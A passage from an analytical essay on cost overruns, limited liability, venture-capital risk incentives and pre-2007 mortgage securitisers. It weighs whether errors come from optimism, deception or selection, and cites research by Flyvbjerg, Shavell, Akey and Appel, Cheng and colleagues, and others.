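| **Interests conflict** | Deception (announced release dates for computer games) | Both (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

Comparing railways with roads offers a partial test of whether forecasting errors are deliberate. Rail projects typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, whereas road agencies tend to receive a block of money to divide among their projects, so rail promoters have more to gain from a flattering forecast. Cost overruns averaged 45% for rail and 20% for roads in data Flyvbjerg reported in 2005. Rail forecasts greatly overestimated traffic, while road traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast. In a study of the causes given for inaccurate traffic forecasts,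 "deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause for 25% of rail projects and for no road projects. However, planners also build more roads than railways and so have more chances to learn, which may explain some of the difference.

The Sydney Opera House met the conditions for both honest error and deliberate understatement. It was a unique building, and Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted it under way before an election he might lose. Construction began in 1959, before the drawings or the funds were complete, on a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars. According to Bob Carr, a later premier, Cahill told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost 102 million dollars.

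Kim Utzon, the architect's son, maintains that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, which would put the real budget at about 56 million dollars. On his account, deliberate understatement for political reasons explains about 49 million of the 95 million dollar overrun. He had reason to defend his father, but even he attributes the other 46 million to later changes and mistakes.

The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France is harder to classify. When Eurotunnel, the private company behind it, sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget according to Flyvbjerg's 2005 figure, and the 2009 paper puts the real cost at double the forecast. The shares more than tripled in price before the overruns emerged, then lost two-thirds of their value twice. The tunnel was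 a one-off and its promoters needed investors' money, so the table predicts both delusion and deception.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think deception mattered more than honest error in both cases. Their evidence for the Opera House is Carr's account of what Cahill ordered. For the tunnel, they point to a misleading forecast and people who gained from it, but both would also be there if the promoters had been sincere. The shareholders presumably believed the forecast, since they risked their own money on it. Their losses also cast some doubt on Flyvbjerg and colleagues' recommendation that private financiers be required to put up at least a third of the capital at their own risk, because private investment in the tunnel did not make the forecast any better.

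### The dispute over "error or lie"

Much of this research builds on a 2002 article by Flyvbjerg and two co-authors, who asked in its title whether underestimated costs were "error or lie". Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call this a false choice. They attribute overruns mainly to the complexity of large projects and to changes in what the builders are asked to build. They also object to the baseline, the early estimate with which researchers compare the final cost. The 2002 article used the budget at the time of the decision to build, but Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the later budget at the signing of the contract, which usually makes the measured overrun smaller.

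The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Suppose a government approves a railway at $100 million. By the time it signs the contract, the design has two more stations and the price is $140 million. The final cost is $150 million. The overrun is 50% measured against the estimate at approval, but about 7% measured against the contract price.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is appropriate for judging the builder, and the earlier budget for judging whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They deny having presented delusion and deception as alternatives, since the 2009 paper had called them complementary. They accept that changes in scope cause overruns but do not regard them as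 the root cause, because planners know that designs grow and still fail to allow for it. They also point out that an earlier study by Love, which measured overruns from the contract price, found them in 55 of 58 Australian projects. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) responded in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in this field rests on flawed methods.

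Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right about the baseline, but their argument about root causes goes too far. If voters ask for two extra stations and get them, part of the "overrun" paid for those stations, and the estimate for the original line may have been accurate.

Swedish records suggest that governments commit to projects years before formally approving them, when the estimates are still rough. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Governments rarely dropped a project once it was in the plan. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at formal approval. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which draws up the plans, though his results do not favour the agency. Most of the rise came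 from a minority of projects with very large increases, and the most common change was close to zero. This pattern is hard to reconcile with planners routinely understating every estimate.

### Why an average overrun does not reveal its cause

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes should produce overestimates of cost about as often as underestimates. But 86% of the transport projects in their data ran over budget, so they conclude that the cause must be psychological or political bias.

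Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that this conclusion does not follow. If planners choose projects even partly on estimated cost, they will favour those whose costs they happened to underestimate, just as the most hopeful of the ten battery teams was the most likely to go ahead. They prove that unbiased forecasts will then produce an average overrun among the chosen projects, and that stricter selection makes it larger. They also acknowledge substantial evidence that some planners lie.

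Their result weakens the comparison between roads and railways. Rail projects face tougher competition for funds, which gives promoters a reason to lie but also makes selection stricter. Stricter selection would give rail larger overruns even if every forecaster were honest. The slanted forecasts reported for a quarter of rail projects are better evidence of deception than the difference in average overruns between rail and road.

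In 2005 Flyvbjerg rejected optimism bias as a primary cause of underestimated costs, because forecasts had not improved in 70 years and a whole profession would surely have learned from its mistakes in that time. He has since given psychology a larger role. The 2009 paper gives a good reason for this: a very large project is often a once-in-a-career decision for the person in charge, who may never get the chance to learn. Selection also weakens the 2005 argument. Its effect would persist for 70 years because forecasters whose estimates are right on average have no bias to correct.

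Separating the three causes requires evidence from before the decision. If planners' private estimates were higher than the ones they published, they were lying. If the two matched and were too low for rejected projects as well as approved ones, the planners were too optimistic. If estimates were right on average across all the candidates, the overrun came from selecting projects whose estimates were too low. Researchers seldom have this evidence, and they can't observe what a rejected project would have cost.

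### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which doesn't require knowing whether past underestimates were honest or deliberate. It replaces the inside view with an "outside view", predicting a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar projects. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects large enough for statistical analysis but similar enough to be relevant. The forecaster then records how far each one missed its estimate and uses that distribution to correct the new estimate.

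In a fuller version, he also considers how reliable such estimates have been. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between past predictions and outcomes is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. If past predictions had been useless, the correlation would be zero and the forecast would be the $7 billion average.

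The first practical use came in 2004, for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Judging by the record of 46 comparable rail projects, the line needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and £400 million to reduce the risk of one to 20%.

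Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite the Edinburgh tram as a failure of the method because it cost more than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that a budget with a 20% risk of overrun should be exceeded one time in five, and that the planners had in any case gone back to conventional estimates. The defence is fair, but it would excuse any single overrun, so only results from many projects can test the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count a dozen independent evaluations in its favour. These carry more weight than the group's own endorsement, because the group developed the method for infrastructure and has applied it for clients. Eliasson also cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that overruns fell after Britain introduced the method.

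This success does little to explain why the original estimates were wrong. The method uses the record of similar projects to override the planner's figure, so it would correct a lie, an honest mistake or an estimate that was low by chance in much the same way. The British reforms are especially hard to interpret because the transport ministry changed incentives as well as forecasts. In its guidance, the ministry expected local authorities to pay at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance and all of any increase beyond it. Overruns could have fallen because planners had better forecasts or because their employers now expected to pay for part of any overrun.

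Promoters' responses to a correction would better show whether they understate costs deliberately. If they know that the ministry will add 40% to every rail estimate, dishonest promoters can submit a still lower figure to cancel the correction, while honest ones have no reason to. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that, in either case, adding the same percentage to every project leaves the projects' ranking unchanged. The correction makes the total budget more realistic but doesn't improve the choice of what to build.

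People can also ignore the outside view without intending to deceive. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then admitted that about 40% of the similar teams he could recall had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The estimates were not part of a bid for funding, so optimism is the most likely explanation for them, and it persisted after the team heard how similar projects had gone.

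### Promises as a means of obtaining resources

Explanations based on error and on deception both treat a forecast as a description of the future, whether sincere or not. Harro van Lente, and later Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), add a sociological view by studying promises as a means of obtaining money, staff and allies. A promise that attracts enough support can help make itself true. Once others have accepted it, it also commits its makers to meeting it, or at least appearing to.

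Wachs similarly concluded that officials present transport forecasts as a way to decide whether to build, but use them to commit public funds to a project they already favour. Cahill secured the same kind of commitment by ordering construction to begin before the designs were ready.

An optimistic forecast can help make itself true more easily in new technology than in tunnelling. A low estimate does not make rock easier to drill, but if a developer promises investors a cheap battery, their money may pay for the factory that makes it cheap. The forecast could be too optimistic on the evidence available at the time and still be a sensible bid for support. Competition for funding may also encourage exaggeration. Modest promises lose when funders compare them with bolder ones, and funders who learn to discount every promise penalise anyone who gives an honest figure. Developers may then inflate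 their claims even if they would all prefer to be candid. These incentives don't show us what a developer privately believes, and some people come to believe their own pitch.

Taxpayers who fund a tunnel on a false estimate bear a loss they never agreed to risk. A low budget can also endanger people if managers later cut safety spending to stay within it. Flyvbjerg reports such a link in the American space shuttle programme, where cuts to safety upgrades accompanied budgets that made the shuttle look good on paper. The upgrades were related to the loss of Columbia in 2003, which killed its crew of seven.

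## Limited liability: firms that do not pay for the harm they cause

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose the money they put into it but nothing more. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims or the public bear the rest. This can happen even when nobody has misjudged or misstated the risk.

### A safeguard the owners would refuse

Suppose Ines's battery company has grown and is now worth $50 million. It has started building warehouse-sized battery stores, and there is a 2% chance that one will catch fire and do $1 billion of harm to the town around it. A $3 million fire barrier would halve that chance.

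The average harm, meaning the chance of a fire multiplied by the damage it would do, would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the barrier is well worth its price to society. It is worth much less to the owners, because a fire would cost them only the company, however much damage it did to the town. The barrier would cut their own average loss from $1 million to $0.5 million, so if they care only about money, they will not spend $3 million on it.

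Shavell (1986) worked out the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person or firm is judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If *y* is smaller than *h*, owners who judge a gamble by its average result minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so they take too little care. If *y* is small enough, they take none.

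Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the barrier, the owners have more reason to install it under a negligence rule, because doing so frees them from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only halves their chance of having to pay.

| Value of the firm | Owners' average saving, strict liability | Owners' average saving, negligence | Do they buy the $3 million barrier? |
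|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million | Only under negligence |
| $400 million | $4 million | $8 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

The drawback of a negligence rule is that a careful firm pays nothing for the fires that still happen, so it has no reason to consider whether to build the stores at all. Strict liability gives a small firm only a weak reason to consider this. Even with the barrier, the stores would cost society an average of $13 million, made up of $3 million for the barrier and $10 million in harm. Yet under strict liability, Ines and her fellow owners would build the stores without the barrier for any expected profit above $1 million.

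A better forecast would not change their minds. Even if they thought a fire was five times as likely as it really is, the barrier would save them only $2.5 million. The owners of a $1 billion firm under strict liability would refuse the barrier only if they thought the chance of a fire was below 0.6%, less than a third of the true figure. So when a firm that can pay for the harm refuses the barrier, its owners have probably misjudged the risk. We can't infer what Ines believes from her refusal, because she would refuse even if she judged the risk correctly.

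Competition can make the problem worse. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, argues that limited liability puts firms at a disadvantage if they hold enough capital and insurance to meet their obligations. A rival who could pay for the damage from a fire would buy the barrier and have to pass its cost on to customers, so Ines could undercut him. The market would then select for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, even if nobody set out to avoid responsibility.

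### What happened when parent companies gained protection

Shavell discusses one remedy, extending liability to other parties who have money and can control the firm's conduct, such as a parent company. Some American courts did this for toxic waste until 1998, when the Supreme Court stopped them. The change let researchers see what firms do when they expect to pay for less of the harm they cause.

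Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make those responsible for a toxic site clean it up, even after the site has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, but some cost far more than the polluter can pay. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell, which filed for bankruptcy, but recovered only a fraction.

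Many plants belong to subsidiaries, which are companies that another company owns. The law made the "operator" of a site liable but did not say when that included the parent of a bankrupt subsidiary. The federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states, disagreed. In seven of the eleven regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and in three of those seven, having the power to control it was enough. In the other four, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

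In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. After the ruling, a parent company had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form or run the polluting plant itself. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, was not enough. Parents with plants in the seven regions therefore gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

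In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used EPA records of toxic emissions to compare plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If emissions fell by 10% where the law stayed the same and by 3% where it changed, the estimated effect would be a rise of about 7 percentage points. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants under the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that differences between companies or industries would not distort the result.

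In the five years after the ruling, affected plants put 5–9% more toxic material into the ground than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Among plants with publicly traded parent companies, the rise was about 17%. Affected plants also became 15–17% less likely to report pollution-preventing changes to equipment or production processes. These records show whether a plant made such a change, but not how much it spent. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, continued as before. Akey and Appel detected no change in output or employment, so the extra pollution probably came from less prevention rather than more production.

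Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parent companies that stood to gain most outperformed those of other parent companies by roughly one percentage point. Share prices did not react to the decision itself, perhaps because the judges' questions had already made the outcome clear.

The comparison isolates the effect of incentives unusually well, because the ruling neither replaced managers nor gave them new information about the chemicals. Habitual optimism about pollution among a company's managers should have affected its plants in both groups of regions. A local recession or a shift in public attitudes should also have affected plants without a parent company, but their emissions did not rise. Akey and Appel also did not detect a rise in air or water pollution, which the EPA rarely pursued under this law. The extra ground pollution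 came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit, which were the most likely to go bankrupt and leave a parent with the bill.

Executive pay seems to have mattered too, because the rise occurred mainly in companies whose executives gained most from swings in the share price. Critics also blame this kind of pay for risk-taking in banks. Akey and Appel advise caution about their finding on pay, because the plants they compared within these smaller groups also differed in other ways.

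The experiment shows what changed managers' conduct but not what they were thinking. Some may have known exactly how much harm the waste could do and decided it was no longer their company's problem. Others may have come to believe the waste was harmless once being wrong would cost their company less, which would be motivated reasoning. The experiment also concerns routine pollution from existing plants, which other environmental laws still regulated. Limited liability could have a larger or smaller effect on the risk of a rare disaster from a new technology.

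The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Akey and Appel (2018) put the rise in emissions at 10%. Nearly 85% of the records for individual chemicals show no ground emissions, which makes a percentage rise hard to interpret. However, emissions also rose among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. The companies report the figures themselves, but an EPA audit found them within 3% of its surveyors' estimates in most industries. Oren Sussman, a finance scholar at Oxford, called the work careful in a conference *Discussion* (2019). Akey and Appel acknowledge that research on a related question, whether firms close to bankruptcy gamble at other people's expense, has produced conflicting results.

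### Why a fund may want a bigger gamble than the founder

New technology companies often raise money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in many young firms. Most of a fund's gains usually come from one or two companies that return at least ten times what it invested in them. The fund can lose no more than it invested in each of the others.

Suppose a fund holds shares in fifty start-ups. Each can follow a careful plan that will make it worth $20 million, or a bold plan with a 5% chance of making it worth $600 million and a 95% chance of making it worth nothing. The bold plan is worth $30 million on average. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least two of the fifty bold plans succeed, in which case the fund does better than it would with fifty careful plans. A founder who owns a fifth of one company would give up a guaranteed $4 million and have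 a 95% chance of ending up with nothing.

Now suppose the bold plan also has a 15% chance of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders, but only when the company fails anyway. The average harm of $15 million exceeds the plan's extra $10 million in value, so society would be better off with the careful plan. The fund still prefers the bold plan, because the company would already be worth nothing and could not pay for the harm.

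The founder's caution could protect outsiders in this example, but the fund has ways to overcome it. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that funds and founders strike an implicit bargain. The founder pursues the high-risk strategy, and in return the fund lets him sell some of his shares early if the company grows, lets him keep his job if it struggles, and limits the damage to him if it fails.

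Funds also buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid first if the company sells for a disappointing price. Suppose a fund invested $15 million for half of a company, with the right to take its $15 million back before anyone else is paid. If the company sells for $20 million, the founder and other holders of ordinary shares get $5 million instead of $10 million. If it sells for $600 million, the fund gets more by converting its shares into ordinary ones, and each side gets $300 million. The fund's right to be paid first halves the founder's reward for a modest success but doesn't reduce his reward for an enormous one, so the bold plan looks better to him than it would if everyone held ordinary shares.

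The traditional account of venture capital, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, explains the same contracts differently. It holds that funds sit on boards and replace weak founders to stop them from wasting investors' money, and that only founders who believe in their own ability will agree to give investors preferred shares. Broughman and Wansley find this hard to reconcile with recent trends, since founders now keep more control and stay in charge longer, and some funds promise never to remove them.

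If Broughman and Wansley are right, reckless ventures do not require overconfident founders. A cautious founder with accurate beliefs could run one because his investors reward him for it. Their theory also allows for selection, since funds look for founders who like risk. But the argument is mainly a mathematical model, and the bargain between investors and founders is difficult to observe because nobody writes it down. The evidence that most gains come from a few companies is firmer, and includes earlier studies of venture returns that Broughman and Wansley cite.

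### When a scandal costs investors no more than a failure

In *Taming Unicorns*, Wansley (2022) applies similar reasoning to misconduct by unicorns, which are private start-ups worth more than $1 billion. In a summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), he gives examples that harmed people other than investors. Theranos supplied nearly a million blood tests that it later had to void or correct. Uber built software to spy on regulators and help its drivers evade enforcement, and Juul advertised nicotine vaping devices to minors.

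Wansley argues that a venture capitalist sees no significant difference between a start-up that collapses in scandal and one that never finds a market, because both investments are worth nothing. Investors need not want anyone to come to harm. But when the worst outcome for the fund is an ordinary loss, it has a financial reason to allow a shortcut that endangers other people if the shortcut could make the start-up one of the fund's few great successes.

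He also thinks that misconduct is easier to hide in a private company. Short sellers can profit from exposing a public company by betting that its share price will fall and then publishing evidence of wrongdoing, but hardly anyone can do this with a private company. Nathan Anderson exposed the electric truck company Nikola in this way after it went public. He reported that Nikola had towed a prototype to the top of a hill and filmed it rolling down, and the company's shares lost more than half their value.

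Investors who spot a problem in a private company simply decline to invest, and the founder can try the next fund. The founder needs only one investor to say yes, so the money tends to come from whoever is most credulous or most fond of risk. This resembles the example of the ten battery teams, where the most optimistic estimate decided the outcome.

Wansley supports much of this with theory and well-known scandals, and he concedes that it is not yet clear whether unicorns misbehave more than other companies. Better data on fraud have since appeared. In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 614 cases of alleged fraud at American start-ups backed by venture capital. They also examined companies that had just gone public, all of which outsiders scrutinise closely, and found that those with venture backing were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than comparable companies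 without it.

The details support only part of the argument about investors. Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. Venture capitalists therefore seem to restrain fraud when they have the power to, and to increase the danger when they give that power to founders. Broughman and Wansley would reply that giving founders control is part of the deal investors make with them. Dyck and colleagues also found more fraud where contracts gave founders less in ordinary outcomes and a larger share of extreme ones, as the theory of preferred shares would suggest.

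Dyck and colleagues found that the way a company was governed was 5.6 times as informative in predicting fraud as the founder's age, sex, education and business experience. They did not measure optimism or overconfidence, so their result cannot rule out psychological explanations in favour of structural ones. Their cases include lawsuits that courts dismissed, and many of the victims were investors. Fraud is also an imperfect measure of danger to the public, since a start-up can endanger people without committing fraud, or defraud its investors without hurting anyone else.

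Public trading does not always protect outsiders either. After the *Bestfoods* ruling, emissions rose most at plants with publicly traded parent companies. Short sellers profit from exposing problems that will cost a company money, but the ruling had made pollution cheaper for these companies, so short sellers had less to gain from exposing it.

### Reputation, insurance and the founder's own losses

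A good reputation can be worth more than a company's buildings and machines, so founders who want to start another company, and investors who want to back one, should have something to lose from a scandal. Dyck and colleagues tested this for founders by matching those accused of fraud with similar founders who were not. After the accusations, the two groups founded about the same number of new venture-backed companies. Dyck and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on public companies, which found serious consequences for executives who committed fraud. They also cite a study, with data ending in 2005, in which financial markets penalised venture capitalists linked to fraud at companies they had taken public. Reputation may therefore restrain investors more than founders, or it may have been a stronger restraint in the past.

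Insurance could make a firm pay for harm that exceeds its assets, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. Cover for the full $1 billion would cost Ines's company at least $20 million, the average harm. Of that, $19 million would pay for losses that the town would otherwise bear, so the owners would rather not buy it.

If the law required them to buy insurance, the effect would depend on what the insurer could check. An insurer who could check for the fire barrier would charge $10 million less to a company that had one, and Ines would spend $3 million on the barrier to get the discount. An insurer who could not check would charge the same either way. The owners would then have no financial reason to install it, or to take cheaper precautions that they might have taken without insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds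 that such rules can wrongly exclude people who have little money but whose activities are worth allowing. These conclusions come from models, but some precautions are also hard to check in practice. An inspector can find a missing fire barrier more easily than a manager who discourages engineers from reporting bad tests.

The founder's own exposure is a limited safeguard. Ines would lose her job and most of her savings in a bankruptcy, so she has a reason to avoid one that a fund with fifty companies lacks. Selling shares early reduces that exposure. Even if she sells none, she can lose her stake only once, so she loses no more from a fire that does $1 billion of harm than from one that does $50 million.

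Criminal law can add to what she stands to lose. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people whose assets are too small for a fine or a lawsuit to matter. The limit on investors' losses may also be less secure than they assumed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) points out that when a company collapses, people who have lost money often look for somebody richer to sue. A fund that expects such lawsuits has a reason to care how its companies fail.

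## Mortgage securitisers who bought homes before the 2007 crash

Public records show what people in the American mortgage business did with their own money before the financial crisis. These records are better evidence of what people believed than the study of the *Bestfoods* ruling, which could not show what the polluting companies' managers thought about the danger.

Before the 2007 crash, many lenders sold the mortgages they made to investment banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans and sold investors claims on the monthly payments, a practice called securitisation. Holders of junior claims took the first losses, and holders of senior claims lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Senior claims were therefore nearly safe as long as defaults were roughly independent. Suppose a pool contains just two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior claim loses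 money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the two borrowers always default together. A nationwide fall in house prices makes borrowers much more likely to default together.

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) sets out two rival accounts of what the makers of mortgage-backed securities expected. One is that they knew of the danger. The official inquiry into the crisis wrote that alarm bells "were clanging inside financial institutions", and lawsuits have uncovered emails in which traders called their own products garbage. In 2005 one trader wrote a parody of "Ice Ice Baby" about issuing more securities even as a housing bubble loomed, according to a 2013 working paper by Cheng and colleagues.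 The other account is that they did not see the danger. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who worked with the financial products arm of the insurer AIG, told investors he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose one dollar on its mortgage deals.

Neither kind of evidence settles much. Lawyers pick the most damaging emails they can find, and Cassano had every reason to sound calm.

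### What the managers did with their own money

Cheng and colleagues instead examined what securitisers did with their own money. They took the list of 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and selected 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. They chose mid-level managers because they had to understand how the securities were priced, and because the incriminating emails rarely came from top executives. They then used public records to trace the homes each manager had owned.

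A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so people who expect prices to collapse have a strong reason not to buy one, whatever their employer rewards them for. Owning shares in their employer would be less reliable evidence of what they expect, since people hold those partly out of loyalty.

Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with two groups that had no special knowledge of housing. The first was 400 equity analysts who worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but followed companies outside homebuilding. The second was 400 lawyers outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and location.

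The market-timing test is whether managers sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006, as they might have done if they knew that a crash was coming. This test is demanding, because moving house is expensive and even someone who recognises a bubble may not know when it will burst. The caution test is easier to pass, since a worried manager only had to refrain from buying. It counts purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, but not purchases of first homes, which people often buy because they have reached a certain stage of life.

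The managers passed neither test. They kept buying homes during the boom, and in 2005 they sold homes without replacing them at a rate of 0.024 per homeowner, compared with 0.044 for analysts and 0.060 for lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, they were no more likely than analysts to sell in any of the three boom years.

| Year | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers | Adjusted gap, managers minus analysts | Adjusted gap, managers minus lawyers |
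|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.054 | +0.034 | +0.035 |
| 2005 | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.082 | +0.068 | +0.037 |
| 2006 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.062 | +0.029 | +0.002 |

The first three columns of figures give purchases of second or costlier homes per homeowner. In 2005 the managers made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners. The adjusted gap with the analysts that year is significant at the 1% level, but no other gap in the table is significant even at the 5% level. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that managers were not unusually wary than that they were unusually hopeful. The managers had also bought significantly more than both other groups in 2002, before the steepest rise in prices, so some of the 2005 gap may reflect a long-standing tendency to buy more property.

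### Could a manager who knew have bought anyway?

A manager with a large bonus might buy a holiday home for pleasure even if he expected its price to fall. The managers' average stated income when they bought rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But managers who knew that housing was about to collapse should also have known that their bonuses would not last, and so have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. Instead, they paid 3.4 times their income on average, up from 3.2. This is weaker evidence than the purchases themselves, because the income figures come from mortgage applications and are noisy. In 2007 and 2008, the managers also sold homes they had bought in the boom more often than the other groups did, which suggests that they had expected to go on earning as much as before.

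A buyer who feared a crash could also have shifted risk to his bank by borrowing as much as possible and by buying in one of the American states where lenders usually can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other property. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of either. The typical loan stayed close to 80% of the home's price throughout, and managers did not favour those states any more than analysts did.

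If the managers planned to profit from the bubble and sell near the top, they did it badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's returns with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had left all three groups worse off, and it had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who invested in them, although the sellers were supposedly the ones who knew how bad the loans were. The managers sold slightly more homes than the other groups after 2006, but the difference came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

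In Southern California, where prices rose and fell far more than in New York, the gap between managers and analysts was even wider. The Californian figures cover only 52 people, but they contain no evidence that a more extreme boom made managers more careful.

### What a home cannot reveal

The managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. A manager could have known that many of these loans would fail and still have expected prices in his own suburb to hold. Cheng, Raina and Xiong point out in a summary of their study that their evidence doesn't contradict the finding that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards. They argue that if Wall Street was complicit in that, it did not expect a wider crash to follow.

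Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments either. Some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing shares, although such bets are expensive and only loosely track the price of a particular house. The study also does not rule out that the managers were unlucky rather than biased, since even someone reasoning well from the available information might have missed the bubble.

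The sample also has a selection effect. Anyone who saw the danger early and left the business by the end of 2005 was unlikely to attend its 2006 conference, so the managers who stayed may have been more optimistic than those who had worked in the business a few years earlier.

The test is also better at detecting certainty than worry. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that prices will fall by 30% and an 80% chance that they will rise by 10%. He expects an average gain of 2%, so he may well buy. Yet a 20% chance of a national crash would alarm anyone responsible for securities that depend on avoiding one. The purchases are therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis that Cheng and colleagues set out to test, that managers thought a crash was likely and imminent, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that managers saw a moderate risk and accepted it. The purchases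 also don't show how much managers cared about borrowers who might be evicted or taxpayers who might have to rescue their banks, because a home exposes its owner only to his own loss.

### Executives who lost fortunes and still came out ahead

A similar dispute concerns bank chief executives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay. Executives who saw the crisis coming should have sold, but few did. By the end of 2008 the executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares. A few very large holdings raised this average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched official filings for transactions that would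 have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also asked whether banks did better when the chief executive had more to lose. If anything, those banks did worse. When the amount he stood to gain or lose from a change in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's return between July 2007 and December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that he owned had no clear relation to its return. After allowing for other differences between banks, they found that large cash bonuses and stock options did not predict worse results. They think the executives took risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

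However, because shareholders have limited liability, an executive who serves them faithfully may still take risks that fall on depositors' insurers and taxpayers.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that a count of losses in the crash leaves out the money executives had already taken home. They studied the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Measured from the peak share price, each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper. But from 2000 to 2008, the Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. No executive had to pay back a bonus when the profits behind it disappeared. The teams' holdings at the start of the period had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million, so both came out well ahead,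 while people who had held the banks' shares throughout lost most of their investment.

An executive can have a financial reason to risk a collapse even if his losses in it later make that seem impossible. Suppose a risky policy adds $5 million a year to his pay, which he keeps whatever happens later. Each year it also brings a 10% chance of a collapse that would wipe out his $40 million in shares. His average loss is $4 million a year, so the policy leaves him $1 million a year better off on average.

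Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who kept so many shares had not foreseen an imminent collapse, and they say their figures do not prove that pay affected any decision. They argue, correctly, that the executives' losses do not rule out a role for incentives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz have the broader sample, but they mainly compare executives with more and less at stake in the same industry. If nearly all of them were paid in ways that rewarded short-term results, this comparison would reveal little about how such pay affected the industry as a whole.

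### A crash that nobody thought about

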